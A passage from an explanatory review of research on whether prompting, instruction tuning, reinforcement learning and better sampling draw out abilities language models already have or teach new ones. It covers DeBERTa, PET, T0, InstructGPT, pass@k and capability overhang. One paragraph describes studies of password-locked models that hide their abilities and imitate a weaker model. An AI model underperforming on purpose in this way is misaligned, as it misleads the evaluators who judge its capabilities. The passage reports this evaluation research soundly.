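| WebQuestions | DeBERTa 1.5B | 1.5 | 5.1 | 9.9 |
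| | GPT-3 1.3B | 4.6 | 9.2 | 19.6 |

With one demonstration, DeBERTa averaged 68.4 on SuperGLUE, nearly matching the 68.9 of the full GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. DeBERTa could also use some of the invented words from Brown and colleagues' study. When the prompt defined a "Burringo" as a car that accelerates very fast, DeBERTa wrote "We were driving a very fast Burringo."

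DeBERTa was much worse than the similar-sized GPT-3 at recalling facts. Samuel suggests that during training a masked model can often find the missing words elsewhere in the text, so it has less need to store facts in its weights. DeBERTa also translated less well, probably in part because its training text was almost entirely English.

The comparison in the table favors DeBERTa in one respect, because training it took about 8.0 × 10²¹ calculations, more than three times the 2.4 × 10²¹ for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3. DeBERTa went through its training text dozens of times, covering a trillion tokens in all, though it had to predict only 15% of them. But the extra computation cannot explain why DeBERTa nearly tied with the full GPT-3. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters when the amount of text is fixed, and by that estimate DeBERTa used only about a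 fortieth as much as the full GPT-3.

In other respects, the comparison put DeBERTa at a disadvantage. Except in translation, Samuel used the prompts from the GPT-3 study and did not look for ones that suited DeBERTa. Its SuperGLUE scores fell when prompts contained more than about eight demonstrations, probably because it had been trained on texts of at most 512 tokens and handled longer prompts poorly.

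This is a cleaner case of elicitation than the tuned prompts for BERT, because Samuel did not fit his prompts to hundreds of known answers. His main choice was the number of masks, and on a translation test the scores were similar with two masks (22.4 BLEU), three (23.7) and four (23.9). He first had to repair the public code, which, among other faults, used the wrong name for the model's output weights. This may help explain why nobody had noticed the ability earlier.

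The near-tie on SuperGLUE reflects DeBERTa's grasp of English more than its use of demonstrations. DeBERTa scored 65.4 without demonstrations, and several demonstrations added only 4.2 points, about the same as the 4.1 they added for the small GPT-3. On the Winograd schemas, however, demonstrations raised DeBERTa's accuracy by 11.6 points but did not raise the small GPT-3's.

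## Small tuned models that matched or beat GPT-3

DeBERTa came close to GPT-3 on SuperGLUE without any change to its weights. From 2020 onwards, other researchers tuned the weights of their models, and several matched or beat GPT-3 on some tests with a small fraction of its parameters. These results support the elicitation view only if the tuning exposed abilities the small models already had rather than teaching them new ones.

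### Tuning on 32 examples

Schick and Schütze (2020), in *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, adjusted the weights of a small masked model using 32 labelled examples per task, the same number GPT-3 had received in its prompt on SuperGLUE. The model was ALBERT, a variant of BERT with 223 million parameters, and the method was pattern-exploiting training (PET).

A pattern turns each input into a sentence with a blank. For yes-or-no questions about a passage, one pattern was:

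```
[passage] Question: [question]? Answer: ____.
```

Each possible answer has a label word, here "yes" or "no". ALBERT gives every word a score for the blank, and PET compares only the scores of the label words:

```
P(yes) = exp(score of "yes") / [ exp(score of "yes") + exp(score of "no") ]
```

If "yes" scores 3 and "no" scores 1, the probability of "yes" is 88%. Training raises the score of the correct label word. Because 32 examples are too few to show which pattern works best, PET uses several:

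1. Tune three copies of the model on each pattern, using the same 32 examples.
2. Let all the copies together label up to 20,000 unlabelled examples, giving more weight to patterns that worked well before tuning.
3. Train a single ordinary classifier on those labels.

An iterated version adds rounds in which the copies retrain on examples that other copies labelled. The table gives scores on the SuperGLUE test set. In ReCoRD, the model must fill in a name missing from a sentence about a news story.

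| Model | Average | CB | RTE | WiC | ReCoRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, 32 demonstrations | 71.8 | 75.6% | 69.0% | 49.4% | 90.2% |
| ALBERT with PET | 74.0 | 87.2% | 67.2% | 50.7% | 85.4% |
| ALBERT with iterated PET | 75.4 | 88.8% | 70.8% | 49.3% | 85.4% |

It is fairer to say that ALBERT matched GPT-3 than that it beat it. On three of the tests (CB, RTE and a reading test called MultiRC), Schick and Schütze repeated the tuning with different random sets of 32 examples. Averaged over the three tests, the scores were 68.0, 63.2 and 67.6, against 65.4 for GPT-3. When they replaced their own patterns with the one Brown and colleagues had used for each test, PET averaged 63.1. The tuned copies alone did slightly better than the final classifier, so the unlabelled data did not explain the result.

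The same three tests give a good idea of what the 32 examples contributed. With patterns but no labelled examples, ALBERT averaged 38.5. With labelled examples but no patterns, it averaged 43.0, and with both, 66.6. On RTE, ordinary training on the 32 examples left accuracy at 50.2%, about the same as guessing, so the examples can't have taught ALBERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. Most of that ability must have come from pretraining. But the patterns alone reached only 55.0%, while PET, which used both, reached 69.8%. BERT and GPT-2 had also done little better than chance on RTE with every prompt that researchers tried, and ALBERT's result suggests that a model can fail in this way and still have the ability.

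Schick and Schütze also compared tuning with prompting in one model, XLNet. With the 32 examples in its prompt, XLNet got 56.3% on CB and 49.5% on RTE. After tuning with PET on the same examples, it got 88.7% and 60.4%. Prompting with examples was evidently a poor way to draw out what this model could do.

The comparison with GPT-3 is less controlled, because ALBERT differs from GPT-3 in much more than size. It reads text in both directions and was trained on different text. It also reuses the same weights in every layer, so its parameter count understates how much calculation it does. The researchers also applied PET to a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters, which averaged 52.0 on the three tests, against 71.8 for ALBERT under the same conditions. The GPT-3 model of about that size averaged 44.0 with demonstrations, and almost all of GPT-2's lead over it came from CB. The PET results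 therefore show that a small masked model had much of GPT-3's ability to understand a passage, but they provide little evidence about small models of GPT-3's own type.

### Tuning on many tasks at once

PET produces a separate model for every task, whereas instruction tuning trains one model on many tasks written out as requests. Researchers then test the model on tasks they left out of the training. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), Sanh, Webson and colleagues did this with T5, a Google model that had learned to fill in missing stretches of text. Their main model, T0, has 11 billion parameters. They held out four entire kinds of task, including judging whether one sentence implies another and working out what a pronoun refers to.

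T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets when neither model was given demonstrations. It also beat the untuned T5 on all 11, so pretraining alone does not explain its scores. But GPT-3 was weakest without demonstrations. On RTE, its published accuracy was 63.5% with none and 72.9% with 32. Sanh and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on RTE themselves, using ten prompts. The prompt from Brown and colleagues gave 58.8% accuracy, and the other nine gave accuracy close to chance. Sanh and colleagues took this to suggest that T0 may be more robust to different wordings. The results also mean that a model can beat zero-shot GPT-3 on RTE largely by interpreting the prompt correctly.

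Wording could also hurt T0's accuracy. On HellaSwag, its median accuracy rose from 33.7% to 57.9% when the researchers removed the instructions and had it just continue the text.

*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) had applied much the same method to FLAN, a model with 137 billion parameters, and found large gains on types of tasks held out of the tuning. Tuning made a model with 8 billion parameters worse at such tasks, but Sanh and colleagues saw improvements at 3 billion. They suggest that the difference came from T5's fill-in-the-gap pretraining and their own more varied prompts. If they are right, there is no fixed minimum model size for instruction tuning to work.

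Chung and colleagues (2022) later combined the two lines of work in Flan-T5, a set of models with 80 million to 11 billion parameters. According to *Transformer models* (2023), they tuned the models on 1,836 tasks. *The Flan Collection* (2023) examined the tuning data using the 3-billion-parameter model. It reported scores on eight tasks used in the tuning separately from scores on two held-out collections of tasks. One of those collections, BIG-Bench Hard, has 23 tasks on which Google's much larger PaLM had done worse than people.

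A model can also be tuned to use demonstrations. In *MetaICL*, Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained a GPT-2 model with 770 million parameters on prompts that each contained 16 examples of one task and a new input to answer. They tested it on 52 tasks, none of which overlapped with the tuning tasks in the same experiment. The table shows average scores with 16 demonstrations, using the channel method.

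| Tuned on → tested on | GPT-2, untuned | GPT-2, tuned | GPT-J 6B, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with much data → tasks with little | 43.1 | 49.1 | 48.6 |
| Other tasks → sentence implication | 39.9 | 54.6 | 47.2 |
| Other tasks → question answering | 40.8 | 41.9 | 47.0 |

The tuned model often did as well as GPT-J, which is nearly eight times its size but far smaller than GPT-3. MetaICL is relevant mainly because it substantially improved GPT-2, a model of GPT-3's type, without changing its pretraining. But the tuning gave GPT-2 direct practice in using demonstrations, so it may have taught that skill rather than revealed one GPT-2 already had. Varied tuning tasks helped, as they did in Raventós and colleagues' experiments with linear functions. The model scored 47.2 after tuning on 13 varied tasks and 45.3 after tuning on 13 similar ones, and the difference was larger with the direct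 method.

In *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022), Wang, Mishra and colleagues reported the largest lead over GPT-3. They tuned the 11-billion-parameter T5 on 757 tasks to make Tk-Instruct, then tested it on 119 English tasks from categories they had left out of training. Every model received a definition of the task and two demonstrations. They scored the models by how much their answers overlapped with reference answers.

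| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the answer from a demonstration | – | 28.5 |
| T5, untuned | 11B | 30.2 |
| T0 | 11B | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175B | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT (GPT-3 tuned by OpenAI) | 175B | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11B | 62.0 |
| T5 trained on the test tasks themselves | 11B | 74.3 |

Even a version based on T5-large, which has under a billion parameters, scored 48.0. Its score stopped improving after about 64 examples per tuning task, or about 48,000 in all, but kept rising as the number of tasks grew. This suggests that the tuning did not mainly teach the individual tasks, since more examples of each should then have helped.

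T0's score shows that results depend heavily on how well the tuning matches the test. T0 had the same underlying model as Tk-Instruct and had done well on its own held-out tasks, yet here it barely improved on the untuned T5. Wang and colleagues suspect that their style of instruction was too different from the one T0 was tuned on. In a smaller experiment where the prompt held only a definition, a model tuned on definitions scored 45.0 and one tuned on pairs of demonstrations scored 22.4. The test tasks were new to Tk-Instruct, but it had been tuned on prompts with the same layout, and GPT-3 had not. Part of its 17-point lead over GPT-3 therefore reflects familiarity with the format.

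### Preferred is not the same as more able

Human raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) produced InstructGPT by tuning GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Contractors first wrote good answers for the models to imitate, then ranked the models' outputs. The researchers trained a separate model to predict these rankings and used reinforcement learning to reward InstructGPT for outputs that the separate model scored highly.

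Raters preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt that helped it follow instructions. Differences in pretraining confound this comparison less than those with T5 or ALBERT, because InstructGPT has the same architecture as GPT-3. But the test prompts were the same kinds of request as the training prompts, though they came from different customers. In a sample of the data, nearly half of the requests were for open-ended writing and only 3.5% were for classification.

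Some of GPT-3's apparent weakness came from how people prompted it. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but to GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt only 71% of the time.

A rater may prefer an answer because it addresses the request, keeps to a length limit or avoids making things up. A model can improve in these ways without becoming able to do anything harder. Ouyang and colleagues found that tuning with feedback made their models worse at some standard tests, including French-to-English translation, and they had to mix in more pretraining to limit the damage. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports a task on which a small tuned model did far worse than GPT-3. Models had to use written feedback to remove offensive words from a sentence. The untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time, the largest InstructGPT 35.6%,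 and an InstructGPT of about 1.3 billion parameters only 2.5%, so size mattered a great deal on this task and tuning hardly at all.

### The claim that tuning is superficial

If tuning mostly changes how a model responds, a small amount of it should be enough. *LIMA* (2023) tested this by tuning a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. It proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. Raters preferred the tuned model's answers to those of Alpaca 65B, which had 52 times as much tuning data, and judged them at least as good as those of Google's Bard 58% of the time. These results are again preferences, so they are better evidence about style than about ability.

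*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced URIAL, a method that requires no tuning. It puts a description of a good assistant and as few as three demonstrations before every question. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B did better than their tuned versions in the paper's evaluation. The demonstrations were the same for every question, so they could not have supplied the answers. They showed the model how an assistant writes, which is close to task recognition.

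Other work suggests the same. Hewitt and colleagues (2024), studying instruction following without instruction tuning, also obtained adapted behaviour from a model with frozen weights. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews evidence that tuning mainly changes the probabilities of stylistic words, and that trying to teach a model new facts during tuning makes it hallucinate more. The second finding implies that tuning can add knowledge, but does so badly.

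Other studies found that tuning teaches more than style. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) defined superficial knowledge as whatever a base model could gain from changes to its final layer alone, which turns internal activity into word probabilities. Such changes were enough to make answers safe and inoffensive, but they left a clear gap on school mathematics problems and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) found that scores on many tasks keep rising with more tuning, well beyond the point where a model should have learned the format.

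### Tuned models and base models with demonstrations

Sheng Lu and colleagues (2023) argued that instruction tuning lets a model use in-context learning without being shown any examples. They were trying to explain "emergent abilities", which researchers had reported in large models but not small ones. According to *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025), they ran about 1,000 experiments and found that tuned models without examples could solve largely the same tasks as base models with examples. They inferred that both rely on the same mechanism, and that the reported abilities appear when in-context learning becomes powerful enough for a particular task.

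This account supports the view that tuning elicits existing abilities, but it doesn't settle the dispute about size. If in-context learning becomes more powerful in larger models, those models have gained something, which is close to the acquisition view. Overlap in the tasks that both kinds of model solve is also weak evidence that they share a mechanism, because easy tasks are likely to be easy for both.

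Three members of the same group ran a more controlled test in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025). They tuned 90 models themselves, starting from Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Mistral 7B, so each tuned model had exactly the same pretraining as the base model they compared it with. Across tasks, the scores of tuned models without demonstrations correlated significantly with those of base models given demonstrations. On BIG-bench tasks, which were unlike anything in the tuning data, the tuned models solved nothing that the base models could not solve with demonstrations.

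Tuned models did best on the tasks used in their tuning, less well on related ones and worst on unfamiliar ones. This suggests that tuning taught them something, but that it did not generalize far. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining limits what tuned models can do. Their results support that for one fairly light kind of tuning and six BIG-bench tasks, but do not rule out that heavier training, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning, would get past that limit.

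### How much information tuning adds

Much of this dispute comes from the vagueness of "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced it with a quantity:

```
complexity = length of the shortest program that reaches a given score with access to the model
```

The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the weights, so the measure puts prompting and tuning on one scale. A task is superficial for a model if a short program is enough to get a high score. Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest program that works, but the length of any working program is an upper limit on it.

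Some very small programs produced large gains. The three base models, which had 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, at first solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. Another of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter model's English-to-French score from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU. These programs are too small to contain a course in arithmetic or French, so the gains are strong evidence that the abilities came from pretraining.

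A model can still learn something from a short program, since a rule that swaps two labels takes very few bits. The measure shows how much information the model needed, which is not quite the same as whether the model already had the ability.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also answer the critics. They found that tuning only the final layer, as Chen and colleagues did, produced neither short programs nor high scores, so that method's failure on a task does not show that the task needs much new information. Because their definition specifies a score, a model may need little information to do a task well and far more to do it as well as possible. The 3-billion-parameter model's mathematics score stopped rising only when the program reached about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model.

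Their results from later in training fit the hypothesis less well. The same 3-billion-parameter model solved at most 58.4% of the mathematics problems before its developers' full post-training (all the tuning that follows pretraining) and 82.8% after it. The post-training data included GSM8K's own training problems, which may explain some of the difference. But the researchers had also tuned the base model on an expanded version of those problems, and none of their programs came close to 82.8%.

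## Where drawing out an ability ends and teaching it begins

With enough training, developers could give almost any model almost any ability, so a good score after tuning does not show that the model had the ability beforehand. Long prompts raise the same problem. Gemini translated some Kalamang with a grammar book in its prompt, but nobody would say that the book drew out knowledge of Kalamang that Gemini already had. The elicitation view therefore needs a standard for deciding when a model already has an ability.

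### Succeeding under some prompt

A simple standard is that a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds with at least one prompt. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin suggest that most machine-learning researchers work with something like this in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). The standard sensibly separates what a model can do from what it does with a given prompt. For example, Curie could translate French even though it did badly with OpenAI's zero-shot format.

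A prompt can contain the answer. Harding and Sharadin imagine telling a model "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asking for 23 + 34. The model answers correctly, but this is no evidence that it can add. So they include a requirement from the philosophy of human abilities: a model can do something if, in some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries.

They count a model as "trying" to add if adding best explains its output, without assuming that the model has intentions. They propose testing this by changing the question and checking that the output changes if and only if the sum does. A model that is adding will answer 58 if the question becomes 24 + 34, and will still answer 57 if the word "plus" replaces the sign. A model that is obeying the instruction will answer 57 in both cases.

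The test also catches shortcuts. BERT scored well on standard benchmarks for judging whether one sentence implies another, but McCoy and colleagues (2019) found that it relied largely on simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. It did much worse on examples where those rules gave the wrong answer.

On this account, demonstrations help partly by getting a model to try the right task, while asking it to write out its reasoning makes success more likely once it is trying. This fits the elicitation view well, but the definition of ability is too broad to settle the dispute. It excludes prompts that give away the answer but allows prompts that teach the method. Gemini was trying to translate Kalamang when it had the book in its prompt, so if it had succeeded reliably, the definition would imply that it had been able to translate Kalamang all along.

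The opposite problem arises when a model never tries. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could make a model produce hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but Harding and Sharadin think we would want to say it had lost the ability. They suggest counting only actions that the model has some real probability of taking.

Researchers have built models that come close to this. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models that show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. Someone without the password could try thousands of prompts and wrongly conclude that the models lack these abilities. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), which used similar models, fine-tuning was the best way to recover the hidden abilities without the password,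 and few-shot prompting worked moderately well.

### Succeeding after a little tuning

If tuning can reveal abilities that prompts miss, perhaps a model has any ability that a small amount of tuning can bring out. Strictly speaking, Harding and Sharadin count a tuned model as a new model. But they accept that if the tuning took very little computation compared with the original training, its success is indirect evidence that the original model had the ability. They think tuning and training differ in degree, which leaves open how little computation the tuning must use to count as such evidence.

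*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measures this by the number of parameters that have to change. The researchers picked parameters at random, trained only those, and compared the improvement with that from fine-tuning the whole model:

```
recovery = (score with a few trained parameters − original score)
           / (score after full fine-tuning − original score)
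```

If the original model scores 20%, full fine-tuning raises its score to 80%, and training a few parameters raises it to 50%, then training those few parameters recovers half of the gain from full fine-tuning. Training only 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gain, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, fitted the results across tasks, model sizes and model families.

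Like Vergara-Browne and colleagues' short programs, the tuning matters here because it adds so little information. If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 of them hold at most 200 bytes, so most of what the tuned model uses must already be in its other weights. A task that required a lot of new knowledge should require tuning many more parameters.

The researchers call this only a "potential route" to telling elicitation from teaching, and there are reasons for caution. "Up to half" is the best case, not the typical one. Some of the gain may come from learning the answer format, as with GPT-2 and the flight requests. A small change can also teach a new rule, such as to swap two labels.

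The count also needs a comparison with skills that a model definitely lacks. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer one, although they measure bits of information rather than parameters. As a model works through its training examples, they record how surprising it finds each correct answer before training on it. An answer to which the model gives a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, 1/4 costs two bits and 1/8 costs three. They then subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples:

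```
excess description length = total cost of the training answers
                            − number of examples × final cost per new example
```

Suppose four answers take 3, 2, 1 and 1 bits, a total of 7, and the finished model needs 1 bit for each new example. Four new examples would take 4 bits, so the model has absorbed 7 − 4 = 3 bits of information that helps it with new cases. If the labels are random, the result is about zero, because nothing in them carries over to new examples.

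In *Bits That Count* (2026), Donoway and colleagues report that drawing out an ability takes far less information than teaching one. When researchers train only a small set of parameters, the results start to fall behind full fine-tuning once those parameters have to absorb too much information. This happened at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for existing abilities and at more than 1 bit per parameter for new ones. In their experiments, a few bits from a single example were often enough to draw out much of a model's best performance on a task it could already do.

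In the most convincing experiment, the researchers first taught a model a skill such as multiplication. A later task that used the skill then needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information, and its learning curve changed from the pattern typical of teaching to the one typical of elicitation. The measure therefore seems to track what a model has already learned, rather than just how hard the task is.

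The theory still does not give a sharp boundary between drawing out an ability and teaching it. The result depends on the training algorithm, so a better algorithm could make the same skill look more like an existing one. The theory also covers only supervised tuning, in which the model trains on correct answers, and does not yet apply to reinforcement learning, where the argument about old and new abilities is now most active.

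### Succeeding once in many attempts

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers use pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

```
pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2%, a pass@10 of 18% and a pass@256 of 99.4%. In practice, researchers do not know p. They draw n samples, count the number c that are right, and work out how often a random selection of k samples would include at least one of them:

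```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If two of ten samples are right, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

Pass@k is too generous a standard for ability when k is large. Harding and Sharadin describe an imaginary model, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every token at random. Given enough attempts, it would solve any problem. Even realistic values of k can reward guessing. On AIME, a US mathematics competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a pass@1 of 0.1% but a pass@1,024 of 64%. Results at large k are therefore weak evidence of ability unless someone checks the reasoning or uses problems whose answers are hard to guess.

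### What reinforcement learning adds to reasoning

Developers train reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts math or programming problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Many people assumed that models discovered new ways of reasoning in this process, much as game-playing systems discover new strategies.

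Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. The table shows results on competition mathematics for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
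|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training made the model about four times as accurate on the problems it had practised when it had one attempt at each, but the base model solved slightly more when both had 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues saw similar reversals in programming and visual mathematics. Given many attempts at the 30 AIME problems from 2024, one base model solved 23. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The researchers concluded that this training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, but does not teach it new ones.

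Guessing does not seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues removed AIME problems that were easy to guess and read the solutions to the hardest of the rest. The base model had answered seven of these correctly. One case was ambiguous, but for five of the other six, the model had used sound reasoning to reach the answer at least once. The sample is small, but the programming results support the same conclusion, because a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of software tests.

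The evidence that base models catch up with trained models is stronger than the evidence that they overtake them. Yue and colleagues also compared six training algorithms on three sets of problems. At 256 attempts, the trained model was slightly ahead of the base model in 10 of the 18 comparisons. The loss of range is clearest after long training, as in the last row of the table.

Training on solutions written by a stronger model, by contrast, raised the score at every number of attempts, as one would expect if it taught the model something new. This difference suggests that pass@k can detect a new ability.

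### Can longer training go further?

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change their result. ProRL (2025) reported that prolonged training widens the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can also take a model beyond what its base model can do. If these results hold up, the limit Yue and colleagues found applies to particular training methods rather than to reinforcement learning in general.

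*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that such training could produce new skills without adding new basic ones, because a model can build a complex skill out of simpler steps it already performs fairly well. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time. Its chance of getting them all right is 0.6²⁰, or about 0.004%, so the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds is less than 1%. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the chance of solving the problem in a single attempt rises to about 36%.

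In this example, training only makes the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but the model can then easily solve a problem it could almost never solve before. Whether that counts as a new ability depends on whether we look at the steps or the whole problem. The paper defines a model as able to do a task if its chance of success is above some threshold, and unable if that chance is practically zero.

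### Better sampling instead of training

If reinforcement learning mainly makes good solutions more likely, better sampling from the base model might have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They sampled complete solutions in proportion to the base model's probability raised to a power, such as 4, which favours solutions the model already found likely.

Suppose a model can begin a solution in two ways. Opening A leads to one solution with a probability of 40%, and opening B leads to two solutions with 30% each. Ordinary sampling picks B 60% of the time. The new method raises the probability of each full solution to the fourth power, which gives A's solution a weight of 0.0256 and B's two a combined weight of 0.0162, so it picks A 61% of the time. Raising only the opening's probability to the fourth power would favour B even more than ordinary sampling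 does, because it would ignore how B's probability is later split between two solutions.

Nobody can list every possible text, so Karan and Du approximated the result. Their program writes a draft, rewrites it from a random point onwards, and compares the probabilities of the two versions to decide whether to keep the new one. This nearly matched reinforcement learning on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and did better than it on a programming test. The method uses no training, example solutions or answer checker, so the improvement must come from the base model. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a version that is 7 to 40 times faster and about as accurate.

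The method seems to work less well on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested it on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter base model. On MATH500 it raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. On AIME problems it gave no consistent improvement over always choosing the most likely token. The length limit may partly explain this, since the share of responses that ended without an answer rose from 12% to 22%.

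Zhang and colleagues then looked for where training had changed the model's choice of tokens. They ran the base and trained models side by side and had the base model write the solution. Wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the researchers used the trained model's token. The models differed at only about 4% of tokens. The table shows accuracy on 120 AIME problems with one attempt each.

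| Method | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, always starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice wherever the two disagree | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice wherever the two disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The trained model normally began its responses with the word "Alright", which accounted for 35% of the gain from training. The word contains no mathematics, so this part of the gain is a very clear case of elicitation.

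Borrowing 4% of tokens from the trained model recovered 90.5% of the gain, but this is weaker evidence that the base model already had the ability than the small percentage suggests. The average solution was 6,217 tokens long, so the trained model chose about 250 tokens in each one, based on everything written so far. The result therefore does not show that the base model could have solved the problems alone. Simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit, which suggests that it mattered what the trained model chose and when.

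The combination also solved more of the problems within 256 tries than the trained model did (67.5% compared with 61.4%). This supports Yue and colleagues' finding that training makes a model's solutions less varied. But the loss of variety appears to be a side effect of how the trained model writes whole solutions, since the combination avoided it and kept nearly all of the gain in accuracy.

### A difference of degree

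A base model that solves a certain problem once in 200 attempts has a 72% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, so it probably counts as able by pass@256. It does not count as able by Harding and Sharadin's standard, because it nearly always fails when it tries. More data about the model would not resolve this disagreement, because the two standards define ability differently.

The standards all limit how much help a model may receive. A prompt, a set of tuned parameters and a large number of attempts all supply information that the model lacked or failed to use. Even picking the one correct solution out of 256 attempts takes up to 8 bits of information, which has to come from an answer checker or a person. So tuning and repeated sampling belong on the same scale as selecting and learning from a prompt, and that scale has no obvious point where drawing out an ability ends and teaching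 it begins.

The distinction is therefore one of degree, but the difference can be large. In Donoway and colleagues' experiments, existing and new abilities differed by a factor of roughly 100, and the existence of intermediate cases is no reason to ignore a gap that large. Reinforcement learning for reasoning seems to be an intermediate case. Some of its gains need only a different opening word, while others depend on hundreds of choices that nobody has yet got the base model to make on its own.

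## How much ability better prompting has revealed

DeBERTa's few-shot ability went unnoticed for more than three years, although its weights never changed. Such a gap between what a trained model does with present methods and what it could do with better ones is called a capability overhang. In March 2023, Jack Clark, who co-wrote the GPT-3 study, wrote that GPT-4 had a capability overhang, as GPT-3 had before it, because neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of the model's abilities at release (quoted by the blogger Willison in *4 items tagged “jackclark”*).

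Hardware overhang, by contrast, is spare computing power. If the computers needed to run a powerful AI system exist before its software does, developers can run many copies of the system as soon as they finish the software.

In January 2026 OpenAI gave "capability overhang" another meaning. *AI for self empowerment* (OpenAI, 2026) defines it as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) applies the term to the gap between those who take advantage of AI and everybody else. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the idea kept coming up at that month's Davos meeting (Fortune, 2026). A firm that never uses a model for its accounts has this kind of overhang even if everyone knows the model could do them. Figures on how widely people use AI therefore don't measure abilities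 that nobody has found yet.

### Demonstrations that show their working

The best-known overhang in GPT-3 involves word problems. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gave models eight demonstrations that included the reasoning as well as the answer. One asked how many tennis balls a man has if he starts with five and buys two cans of three. An ordinary demonstration would give only the answer, 11, but this one first showed that two cans hold six balls and then added five and six.

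The table shows the percentage of school mathematics problems in GSM8K that each model solved. The GPT-3 models here are later versions that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, and their sizes are presumed.

| Model | Parameters | Answers only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, tuned | 350M | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| | 6.7B | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| | 175B | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| LaMDA | 8B | 3.2% | 1.6% |
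| | 137B | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| PaLM | 8B | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| | 62B | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| | 540B | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Small models did worse when they wrote out their reasoning, which was fluent but illogical. Wei and colleagues concluded that the method only helps models with around 100 billion parameters, but in their own results it also helped some smaller models. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM tripled its score. On MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step problems, the same model went from 7.3% to 73.7%, and even the 8-billion-parameter PaLM went from 4.2% to 15.8%.

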